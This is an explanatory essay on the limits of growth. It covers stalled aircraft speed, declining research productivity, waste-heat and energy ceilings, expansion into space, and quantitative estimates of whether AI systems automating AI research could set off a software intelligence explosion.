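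Still, economics was probably the stronger limit. Supersonic flight over the oceans remained legal, and the North Atlantic is one of the world's richest markets, yet no airline replaced Concorde. Airlines also turned down the Sonic Cruiser, which Boeing proposed in 2001 and which would have flown legally at just below Mach 1. They preferred lower fuel costs, so Boeing built the 787 instead.

### Progress by other measures

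Defenders of continued progress can reply that aviation kept improving in ways that customers valued more than speed. From the 707 to the 747, speed rose by only 10%, but seat-miles per hour rose 3.6-fold and operating cost per seat-mile fell by 21%. Range grew too. Singapore Airlines now flies about 9,500 miles nonstop from New York to Singapore, more than twice as far as Concorde could go.

The gain in safety is the most impressive. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That is a 39-fold improvement, or about 8% a year, faster than cruising speed rose in its best decades.

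The reply only partly succeeds, because some of the other measures also levelled off. Larger aircraft accounted for most of the growth in seat-miles per hour, and the Office of Technology Assessment already expected in 1980 that this source of gains was running out. The Airbus A380 has only about 30% more seats than the 747 of 1970 and flies at about the same speed, and Airbus stopped making it in 2021. Since 1970, aviation has made rapid progress in safety, modest progress in the output of a single aircraft, and none in speed.

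### The return of supersonic flight

The regulatory limit on speed may soon rise. On 10 February 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft, the XB-1, faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. The technique, called Mach cutoff, works because sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground. This bends the shock waves back upwards if the aircraft flies high enough and not too fast.

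In June 2025 an executive order required the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA missed that date but proposed a new rule on 30 June 2026. The rule would allow such flights if the boom's pressure at the surface stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about an eighteenth of Concorde's. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a similar measure in March 2026 and sent it to the Senate, and that the FAA aims to finish the proposed rule and another on take-off and landing noise by mid-2027.

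NASA is testing a different approach with the X-59, an experimental aircraft whose long, thin shape spreads out the shock waves so that people should hear a soft thud. Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026) reported that it reached its intended cruising conditions, Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, on 12 June 2026. El Cronista's *NASA’s experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound* (2026) adds that it reached Mach 1.53 in September and that nobody has set a date for commercial flights using the technology. NASA still has to measure the sound on the ground, and the FAA's proposal would not permit thuds above the 0.11 limit.

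Until quieter designs qualify, the new rule would allow only a narrow range of additional speeds over land. Williams put the upper limit for Mach cutoff at about Mach 1.15, or perhaps 1.08 after accounting for weather and terrain. Flying at these speeds would save about an hour between New York and Los Angeles, but the aircraft would already have lost much of its lift-to-drag ratio without gaining much speed.

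Aircraft can fly much faster over the oceans, but fuel remains a problem. Boom's *Supersonic Air Travel Fuel Consumption* estimates that its planned airliner, Overture, will use two to three times as much fuel per seat as premium classes on subsonic aircraft. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, modelled a new supersonic airliner and found that it would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as subsonic aircraft on average, and three times as much as business class in the best case (ICCT 2018). The estimates differ partly because Boom compares Overture only with premium seats, which take up more of the aircraft than economy seats. But even Boom's range includes the 2.8-fold disadvantage that Concorde had against the early 747.

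## Steady American growth from a growing army of researchers

Airliners stopped getting faster around 1970, but the American economy kept growing. Output per person has risen by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, and electricity, cars and computers never raised that rate for long. Meanwhile, the country employed far more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that American research effort grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. If each researcher had kept adding the same percentage to output, growth would now exceed 40% a year.

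Jones's equation for ideas explains the difference by the fishing-out effect. Research effort grew by about 4.3% a year. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, the steady growth rate of productivity is

g = λn/β = 4.3% / 3.1 = 1.4% a year

Income per person rises somewhat faster, since better technology also leads companies to give each worker more machinery.

Kurzweil's doubling of the pace every ten years does not appear in this record. Fourteen doublings between 1880 and 2020 would have made the growth rate 16,000 times as high at the end as at the start. If progress means dollars added per year, the pace does accelerate, because 2% of a larger income is a larger sum, but it takes 35 years to double.

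The equation also shows how much more research faster growth would require. For productivity growth to rise from 2% to 4% a year over a decade, research effort would have to double even if improvements got no harder to find. Because technology would be a third better by the end of the decade, the added difficulty would multiply the required effort by another 2.4. The research force would therefore have to grow about fivefold in that decade, and about twelvefold in the next for growth to double again. It actually grew about 1.5-fold per decade.

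Even steady growth may be hard to keep up. In the 2022 review article described earlier, Jones split American growth of 2% a year since the 1950s into its sources. He attributed about 0.7 percentage points to the rising share of people doing research, 0.5 to longer schooling, 0.3 to better use of talent and 0.2 to a larger share of people in work. None of these four trends can continue forever. Population growth, which adds researchers without changing their share of the population, supplied only 0.3 points.

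### Dividing growth by researchers

Bloom and his co-authors defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. For example, $700 billion of spending at average pay of $100,000 counts as seven million researchers. This method counts spending on laboratory equipment as additional researchers.

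For the whole economy, research productivity fell 41-fold, because research effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth fell by a little under half. That is a decline of 5.1% a year, or a halving every 14 years.

The total could mislead if researchers were spreading out over more products. Twice as many researchers working on twice as many products might improve each one as fast as before. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied single products, including chips and new drugs, and found declines there too. Farming is an especially clear case because the harvest per acre is easy to measure. The table's ranges for crops come from two counts of research, one covering only work on better seeds and the other adding work on protecting crops from pests and weeds.

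| Area | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1930s to 2000s | −5.1% | 14 years |
| Corn | 1969 to 2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% | 7 to 11 years |
| Soybeans | 1969 to 2009 | −7.3% to −4.4% | 9 to 16 years |
| Wheat | 1969 to 2009 | −6.1% to −3.3% | 11 to 21 years |
| Cotton | 1969 to 2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | 21 years, or no decline |

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* fairly objects that constant percentage growth need not be the benchmark. A farmer may care about extra bushels rather than percentage gains. Measuring absolute gains makes the decline smaller but doesn't reverse it. Productivity in the whole economy rose a little over threefold during the period, so the absolute gain per researcher fell about 12-fold instead of 41-fold, halving every 20 years.

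### Inventions that could happen only once

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, explains the record by particular inventions. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon (2012) divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions. The first, from 1750 to 1830, produced steam engines and railways. The second, from 1870 to 1900, produced electric light, a workable internal combustion engine and running water in city homes. The third began with computers around 1960. Gordon credits the second with some 80 years of rapid productivity growth, which ended around 1972 once its main spin-offs, such as air conditioning and motorways, were in place. The computer revolution brought only a short revival, from 1996 to 2004.

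He argues that many of these changes could happen only once. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, and plumbing ended that work for good. Central heating and air conditioning brought rooms to a comfortable temperature, leaving no need for further improvement. His favourite example is travel speed, which levelled off with the jet airliner. According to the Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers*, he also asks audiences to choose between indoor toilets and everything invented after 2002, and they laugh because the answer is obvious.

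Gordon's forecast is gloomier than this argument alone implies. He assumes that innovation continues at its 1987 to 2007 pace, then subtracts the effects of six "headwinds", including an ageing population, weak schooling, inequality and debt. Together they could cut long-run growth to half or less of the 1.9% a year he finds for 1860 to 2007. In what he calls a "provocative fantasy", growth falls to 0.2% a year by 2100.

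The once-only argument is convincing for each invention he names, since each followed an S-curve to a natural end. But it is much weaker as a forecast, because new S-curves can start, as they repeatedly did in computing.

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at the same university, replies that Gordon neglects the tools of science. The telescope and the microscope opened up fields that nobody could have studied by thinking harder, and cheap computing and gene sequencing are doing the same now. Researchers may have already made the easy discoveries, but better tools keep bringing harder ones within reach. In the equation, better tools reduce β. That surely happens, but the β of 3.1 already includes whatever help tools gave researchers between the 1930s and the 2000s. To raise the growth rate, tools would have to improve faster than they did then.

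Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, attributes the slow growth mainly to delay. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) argue that a technology with many uses raises productivity only after companies have reorganised around it. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they put one large motor where the steam engine had stood. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

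Such a delay also distorts the statistics. Suppose a company with 100 workers takes five of them off production to redesign its work around AI. Statisticians record the same hours but less output, so productivity seems to fall, although the five are building something of lasting value. When the redesign pays off, output rises and the statisticians overstate productivity growth, because they never counted the redesign as an investment. Economists call this dip and rise the productivity J-curve. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago reports that for earlier technologies the dip could last well over a decade, with a total error of more than 10% (Syverson 2026).

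The J-curve is plausible, but it makes the optimistic view hard to refute, since slow growth today fits both a coming boom and no boom. It also does not rule out the other explanation, that innovation has slowed, and Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) accept that some evidence supports this.

### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

In 2023 a study in *Nature* seemed to confirm that breakthroughs were becoming rarer. Park, Leahey and Funk, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the CD index, which measures whether a work displaces its predecessors. Of the publications in the following five years, F cite the paper but none of its references, B cite both, and R cite only the references. The score is

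CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score runs from 1, when later researchers cite the paper but not the work that came before it, to −1, when they always cite both. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which made rival models obsolete, scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham, which used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons and also led to a Nobel Prize, scores −0.22.

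Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. For drug and medical patents, it fell from 0.38 to 0.03 between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed almost constant while total output rose sharply. That would fit well with the economists' picture, in which many more researchers produce the same number of breakthroughs.

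But if a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the original charts. The researchers opened 100 papers and 100 patents that were listed as having no references, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. Such gaps are more common in old records, so better record-keeping alone lowers the average score over time. Without the scores of 1, the decline almost vanishes for papers and shrinks substantially for patents.

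*Nature* published the critique in August 2026 together with a reply. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics, said in Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *More nuanced view decline in scientific innovation* that almost the entire decline disappears. But INSEAD, the business school where Michael Park works, announced that the decline remains large.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) applied the critics' correction to their own data. The disruptiveness score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. But that is only about a fifth of the fall they first reported for the social and physical sciences, so most of the original decline in papers was an artefact. For patents, the corrected fall is 0.155, nearly half the original figure for drugs and medicine.

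Park and colleagues also found serious faults in the critics' main database. A fifth of the works they could check were not research, and the database included 456 *For Dummies* guides, which cite nothing.

Part of the remaining decline may also be an artefact. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* explains that as researchers publish more, there is more to cite. Longer reference lists make later papers more likely to cite at least one of an earlier paper's references, which lowers that earlier paper's disruptiveness score. Alexander Petersen and colleagues adjusted for this and concluded that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has grown since 1980, especially in information technology.

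Park's co-authors responded in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 105 studies, most of which find a decline. Many use some version of the same index, so they could share its faults. The more persuasive studies don't use citations. One, based on the wording of American patents, found that disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Research papers on AI are an exception, as they became more disruptive after 2014.

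Some decline is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. It would also be weak evidence about the speed of progress, because a million extra routine papers lower the average score without slowing anyone down. Bloom and his co-authors provide better evidence because they compare research with results such as bushels per acre.

### What the statistics miss

Growth could also have accelerated without economists noticing. A map or an encyclopaedia on a phone is free, so it adds almost nothing to measured output. Statisticians also struggle to put a value on better quality.

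According to *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox*, from the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future, American GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019 if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate. That is almost a fifth of the economy, or some $12,800 a year for every American. For mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown, the value left out of the statistics would have to have grown by that much since the mid-2000s.

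Surveys can produce numbers that large. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) found that the median American would want $17,530 to give up search engines for a year. But search engines were already in wide use by 2005. GDP also counts what people pay for something, not what they would demand to go without it. Running water was worth far more to people than its price, and the statistics missed that too. Gordon suspects that measurement problems explain the oddly slow growth recorded from 1906 to 1928, when electricity, cars and plumbing were spreading through American cities.

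Philippe Aghion and colleagues made a more direct estimate in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019). When a new product drives out an old one, statisticians often assume that the quality-adjusted price changed like the prices of surviving products, so they miss part of the improvement. Aghion and colleagues estimated that this left out about half a percentage point of growth a year between 1983 and 2013, with little change over the period.

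With an extra half point on top of 2% growth, income would rise about 12-fold over a century instead of sevenfold, but growth would still not accelerate. If growth had really doubled every decade from 2%, the statistics would have to be understating it by two percentage points a year after 10 years, six after 20 and 14 after 30, and no estimate comes near that.

### Productivity since 2020

Output per hour in American business outside farming has grown faster recently than in the 2010s. It was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the quarter's annualised growth rate as 3.6%. Single-quarter figures are unreliable, however, and the bureau has just revised the previous quarter's from 1.4% to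 2.1%. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

Brynjolfsson sees the upward part of the J-curve in these numbers. *Erik Brynjolfsson*, in Barron's, reports his estimate that productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, double the average of the previous decade. geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here* gives the terms of his bet with Gordon, which Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029. Growth has averaged 2.2% for nearly seven years, so it needs to average only about 1% a year over the rest of the period for him to win.

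Winning would not prove that AI was the cause. Syverson points out that growth picked up in mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small and Americans were changing jobs and starting companies at an unusual rate. He also found that sectors that had adopted AI more widely by 2025 tended to contribute more to the acceleration, but the link is weak enough to be due to chance. The link more than doubles in strength if he leaves out retail, where productivity rose sharply with little AI, though he admits that dropping a case that doesn't fit is risky. He thinks AI may well be contributing by now, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

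So far the acceleration is modest. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) puts productivity growth between 1947 and 2007 at 2.3% a year, so the current rate has roughly returned to the post-war average. Syverson calculates that ten years at 2.2% instead of 1.5% would leave income per person 7% higher. Earlier technologies of this kind added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for a decade or two. Achieving a century of 2.2% growth in one decade would require output per hour to rise about 24% a year, a rate no technology has yet produced across a whole economy.

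## Energy, waste heat and the finite Earth

A growing economy usually needs more energy as well as more research. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, an average of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts). They report that it grew by 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024. New sources could supply far more, but nearly all the energy people use on Earth turns into heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space.

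### Which energy warms the planet

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Some of the energy in a car's fuel heats the engine at once, and the rest becomes heat in the brakes, the tyres and the air. A lamp's light warms the walls that absorb it, and a computer turns practically all its electricity into heat. The exceptions are small, such as radio waves that escape into space. Better efficiency reduces the energy a task needs, but the energy it still uses becomes heat.

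Using coal, oil, gas, uranium or fusion fuel adds heat to the planet by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. Solar panels mostly collect sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. They turn part of it into electricity, which becomes heat a little later and somewhere else, so they add heat only if they reflect less light than whatever they cover. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) estimates this added heat at no more than about 30% of the power collected, because the Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and a perfectly black collector would absorb that light too.

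A solar panel can add more heat to the Earth than the electricity it generates if it covers a reflective surface. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the light, turns 20% into electricity, and covers desert sand that reflected 35%. It adds 1.25 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, compared with about three watts for a nuclear power station. Over dark ocean water, it would add almost nothing. Wind, hydroelectric and tidal power also add little, because friction would have turned the moving air and water into heat anyway. Solar power beamed down from satellites adds all its energy as heat, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth.

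### Years until the heat becomes a limit

The physicist Thomas Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, calculated how hot the Earth would become if energy use kept growing. A warm body radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Setting the heat that leaves the planet equal to the heat that arrives gives

T = ((S + W) / (5.67 × 10^-8))^(1/4) + 33

T is the average surface temperature in kelvin. S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 240 watts per square metre averaged over the whole surface, and W is waste heat per square metre. The 33 degrees are greenhouse warming, which Murphy holds constant. With today's waste heat of only 0.04 watts per square metre, the formula gives 15 °C, close to the real average.

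At 1,200 terawatts, waste heat would reach about 2.4 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam put the effect of the greenhouse gases people have added at 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat would be a climate problem of similar size. Murphy's formula gives only 0.6 °C of warming, because it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. With the usual estimates of those feedbacks, the warming would eventually be about 2 °C.

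At about 122,000 terawatts, waste heat would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and the formula gives an average temperature of 63 °C. Engineers could offset some waste heat by reflecting sunlight away. But the Earth radiates only 122,000 terawatts at its present temperature, so keeping it at that temperature would then require blocking all sunlight. Even if engineers also removed the whole greenhouse effect, the surface could radiate only about 200,000 terawatts at that temperature, which would allow less than one more doubling of waste heat.

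If energy use starts at 20 terawatts and grows by a fraction g each year, the time to reach a ceiling is

years = ln(ceiling / 20 terawatts) / ln(1 + g)

| Ceiling | Terawatts | Years at 2.3% a year | Years at 30% a year | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat close to the effect of the greenhouse gases people have added | 1,200 | 180 | 16 | 6 |
| Output of solar panels on all land | 6,000 | 250 | 22 | 8 |
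| Waste heat equal to absorbed sunlight | 122,000 | 380 | 33 | 13 |
| Average temperature at the boiling point of water | 260,000 | 420 | 36 | 14 |
| Whole output of the Sun | 380 trillion | 1,300 | 117 | 44 |

Murphy chose 2.3% because it means tenfold growth per century and roughly fits the historical record. A rate of 30% is the threshold for explosive growth. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect the number of robots to double about every year at first, once robots can build more robots. Binder (2026) gives the figure for solar panels in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* and calculates that a solar industry designed for speed could produce enough energy to double itself within weeks.

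The time it takes to reach the energy ceiling depends on the ceiling's logarithm, so even large errors in the ceiling change that time only modestly. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times today's energy, ten times Binder's figure for land. That tenfold difference adds about a century at 2.3% annual growth but only nine years at 30%.

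At ordinary growth rates, waste heat is not a serious concern. Murphy calls his extrapolation an illustration of absurdity, not a prediction, and notes that growth in energy use has slowed over the past 50 years. Balbi and Lingam found that energy growth of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, which leaves a civilisation plenty of time to change course. But if energy use grew by 30% a year, waste heat would exceed the sunlight Earth absorbs within a working lifetime.

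Nachtrieb and Smith calculate a similarly short time for AI, with the Earth reaching the boiling point of water in 67 years at 15% annual growth, the recent rate for AI's electricity use. But they apply that rate to all the world's energy use, and AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Starting from AI's own consumption of about 0.05 terawatts, the Earth would take about 107 years to reach that temperature at the same growth rate.

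These ceilings still leave room for a great deal of growth. American income per person rises about 7.2-fold in a century. If world energy use grew in step with output, it could increase by that factor twice before reaching 1,200 terawatts, and about four times before waste heat matched absorbed sunlight, at 122,000 terawatts. Heat therefore does not rule out fitting a century of economic growth into a decade. But a world that fitted two centuries of growth into every year would reach 122,000 terawatts in little more than two years.

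### Fuel and materials

If energy use kept growing, the Earth would overheat before fuel ran out, provided that fusion works. Seawater contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, it would last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. It would last almost 900 years if energy use grew by 2.3% a year and 86 years if it grew by 30% a year, in both cases longer than the planet would take to overheat.

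Raw materials could become scarce much sooner. In Binder's design for a fast-growing solar industry, demand for iodine and caesium exceeds known reserves at around 100 terawatts, and demand for tin does near 1,000. His figures also imply that demand for copper would exceed known resources at about 1,700 terawatts, before panels covered a third of the land. Murphy warns that past abundance doesn't guarantee future supply, because miners take the easiest deposits first.

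Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages of materials have never capped economic growth, because producers find substitutes, use less or mine poorer ores. They add that the human body does physical work although it consists mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, so robots might not need rare ones either. This argument is reasonable for the long run, but an industry that doubles every year has little time to make substitutions. Waste heat is a firmer limit because substituting materials can't eliminate it. Davidson and Hadshar agree that energy would ultimately limit the number of robots on Earth.

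### Can output grow without energy?

Economists object that output measures value, which can grow without using more energy. A better medicine can be worth more than the one it replaces and take no more energy to make. In a virtual world running on a fixed number of computers, people could keep inventing things that others would pay for. Murphy accepts that some activities, such as counselling and trading art, involve plenty of money but few physical resources.

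Murphy finds that the energy used per dollar of world output has fallen by only about 1.1% a year, while output grew by about 3% and energy use by about 2%. If total energy use stopped growing and this trend continued, output could grow by only about 1.1% a year.

Even that figure may be too optimistic. Murphy cites one study that found much of Switzerland's apparent saving came from moving industry abroad, and another that found people offset efficiency gains by using more. Efficiency also has physical limits. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90% of their electricity into motion, and LED lamps have reached at least a third of the maximum possible efficiency for white light. Conventional computer chips have more room to improve and could still become about 130 times more efficient.

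For output to grow by 30% a year without using more energy, energy per dollar would have to fall by 23% a year, about twenty times faster than it does now. AI might well use energy more efficiently than people do, but each improvement would delay the heat ceilings only for a limited time. Producing everything with a thousandth of the energy would delay them by about 300 years at 2.3% growth, 26 years at 30% growth and ten years if output doubled every year.

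Murphy also argues that economic output cannot keep growing indefinitely without more energy, however efficient people become. If physical resources stopped growing when they made up half the economy, while total output continued to rise tenfold per century, they would make up 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food, energy and materials would then be almost free. Murphy thinks scarce necessities cannot become that cheap, because one person could afford to buy the entire supply and raise the price. He concludes that their price must settle at some level above zero, and that growth in the rest of the economy must then stop, probably well within a century.

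The example of buying everything is weak. Air is also essential and limited, but it is free because there is more than people want to use. A minimum price would also not be enough to establish Murphy's conclusion. He gives the example of an economy that stops growing once non-physical activities reach 75% of the total. But statisticians weight each sector's growth by its share of spending. If physical goods stayed at 25% of spending and did not grow, while everything else grew by 2.3% a year, the whole economy would still grow by about 1.7% a year.

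Growth would stop only if physical goods' share of spending kept rising toward 100%. That happens when the elasticity of substitution between physical goods and everything else stays below 1, so that extra software or services cannot make up for a lack of energy. Murphy may well be right that people cannot replace food and energy with anything else. If so, output has a ceiling, but it could be anywhere from slightly above today's output to hundreds of times higher, depending on how close the elasticity is to 1.

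### More than one economy per atom

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, tests the idea of endless growth in value against the number of atoms available rather than energy. He calculates that 2% annual growth for 8,200 years would make the world economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, because even light would take far longer. Each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

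Some readers objected that people could get ever more value from the same matter. Karnofsky replied in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* with deliberately generous assumptions. He supposed that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that as many people as there are atoms in the galaxy each had a whole year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that total value after about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, it would have to be worth 20 billion times that total.

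As Karnofsky says, this is not a mathematical proof, because no law of physics limits how much someone might value an experience. It is still strong evidence that 2% growth cannot last for ten thousand years, but it places no useful limit on growth this century. An economy could double every year for up to about 250 years, or every month for 20 years, before meeting the same problem. Karnofsky uses the calculation mainly to show that steady growth is temporary. It does not show whether growth is most likely to slow down, speed up until it meets its limits, or end in a catastrophe.

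### Expansion into space

Moving industry off the Earth would avoid the heat limit, because machines in space can radiate their heat without warming the planet. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. Forethought estimates that solar power throughout the solar system could supply about a billion times as much energy as solar power on Earth. The activities that use this energy would have to move into space too, because any energy sent back to Earth would still become heat there. Davidson and Hadshar expect industrial growth to slow near the Earth's limits until industry can expand into space.

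Once a civilisation uses the whole output of the Sun, it needs other stars, and the speed of light limits how quickly it can reach them. Suppose it spreads in all directions and uses every star within a distance X. The number of stars is roughly proportional to the volume of that sphere, which is proportional to X³. If the edge moves outwards at speed v, the available energy grows at the rate

g = 3v / X

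Here g is the continuously compounded growth rate, and v cannot exceed the speed of light, c, so growth at a constant rate is possible only until the distance reaches 3c/g. That distance is about 130 light years for growth of 2.3% a year, 11 light years for 30%, and 4.3 light years, barely beyond the nearest star, for yearly doubling.

Other stars do little to prolong explosive growth. Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, which uses the density of stars near the Sun, implies that growth of 2.3% a year could continue for about 1,800 years, compared with 1,300 using the Sun alone. At 30% a year, the other stars extend growth from 117 years to 129, and with yearly doubling they add less than one year.

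After that, even expansion at the speed of light allows only the cubic growth that Sandberg described. Expanding for ten times as long gives the civilisation a thousand times as much energy. But the annual growth rate is 3/t, where t is the number of years since the expansion began, so it falls to about 3% after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. Cubic growth also depends on stars being spread evenly in all directions. Our galaxy is a fairly flat disc, so once the civilisation spans the disc's thickness, the number of stars it can reach grows only with the square of time.

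## AI systems that do AI research

The energy and space limits on growth are far off, but the supply of researchers is a nearer limit. Even steady American growth has needed an ever larger research force. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would remove this limit, because machines would do the research themselves. Ord notes that Good's argument relies on each AI system building a better one. But each system may also face a harder job, because earlier systems have already made the easy improvements. Researchers now use Jones's equation for ideas to study which effect is stronger.

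Most of this work concerns software, meaning the algorithms, code and training data behind an AI system. Hardware research has had much better returns, with an r of about 5 for chips. But Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, while a company can use better software almost immediately. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that this faster loop could overcome diminishing returns.

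### The loop in the ideas equation

If AI systems do all the research, the workforce in Jones's equation becomes C × A, computing power multiplied by the efficiency of AI software. The percentage growth rate is then

g = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The next doubling takes less time if r = λ/β is above 1 and more time if r is below 1.

Both cases in the table start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for recent software progress. The first series uses their values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The second uses λ = 0.7 and β = 1, so each doubling takes 23% longer than the last.

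| Doubling | Months taken, r = 1.39 | Total months | Months taken, r = 0.7 | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 16.9 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 12.6 | 8.4 | 25.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 23.8 | 107 |

In the first series, nine doublings take about 1.5 years, and software progress is then more than ten times as fast as it is today. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. No matter how many doublings follow, the total time never exceeds 19 months, so the equation has a finite-time singularity at that limit, where the pace of progress becomes infinite. In the second series, the same nine doublings take almost nine years.

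The 1.5-year figure depends on some generous inputs. A λ of 1.40 means that researchers make one another more productive, the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. Jones's equation normally limits λ to at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 1.9 years.

The projection also covers only software. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold each year and spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold. If those rates held while software progress became ten times as fast, overall AI progress would be about six times as fast.

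Even if r is below 1, full automation could cause a large burst of progress by suddenly enlarging the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. AI models have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so those computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The 20 million figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and it depends on expert-level systems costing no more to run than today's.

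Suppose automation multiplied the workforce by a thousand. With the second series' values, progress would be 126 times as fast. It would then slow with each doubling, returning to its old pace after 23 doublings, or about 18 months. So r determines whether the acceleration sustains itself, while the size of the initial speedup depends mainly on λ and on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once.

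The equation is least reliable for such a jump. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) object that the equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress at once. In reality, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

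### How researchers estimate r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Ho and Whitfill measured improvement by the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given result, and research effort by the number of papers published in each field.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
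| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |

All three central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below it. Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing grew by 130% a year, its staff by 85%, and the efficiency of language models by 110%, all compounded continuously. They gave computing about two-thirds of the weight in research effort, based on its share of spending. This gives

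r = 110% / (0.67 × 130% + 0.33 × 85%) = 0.96

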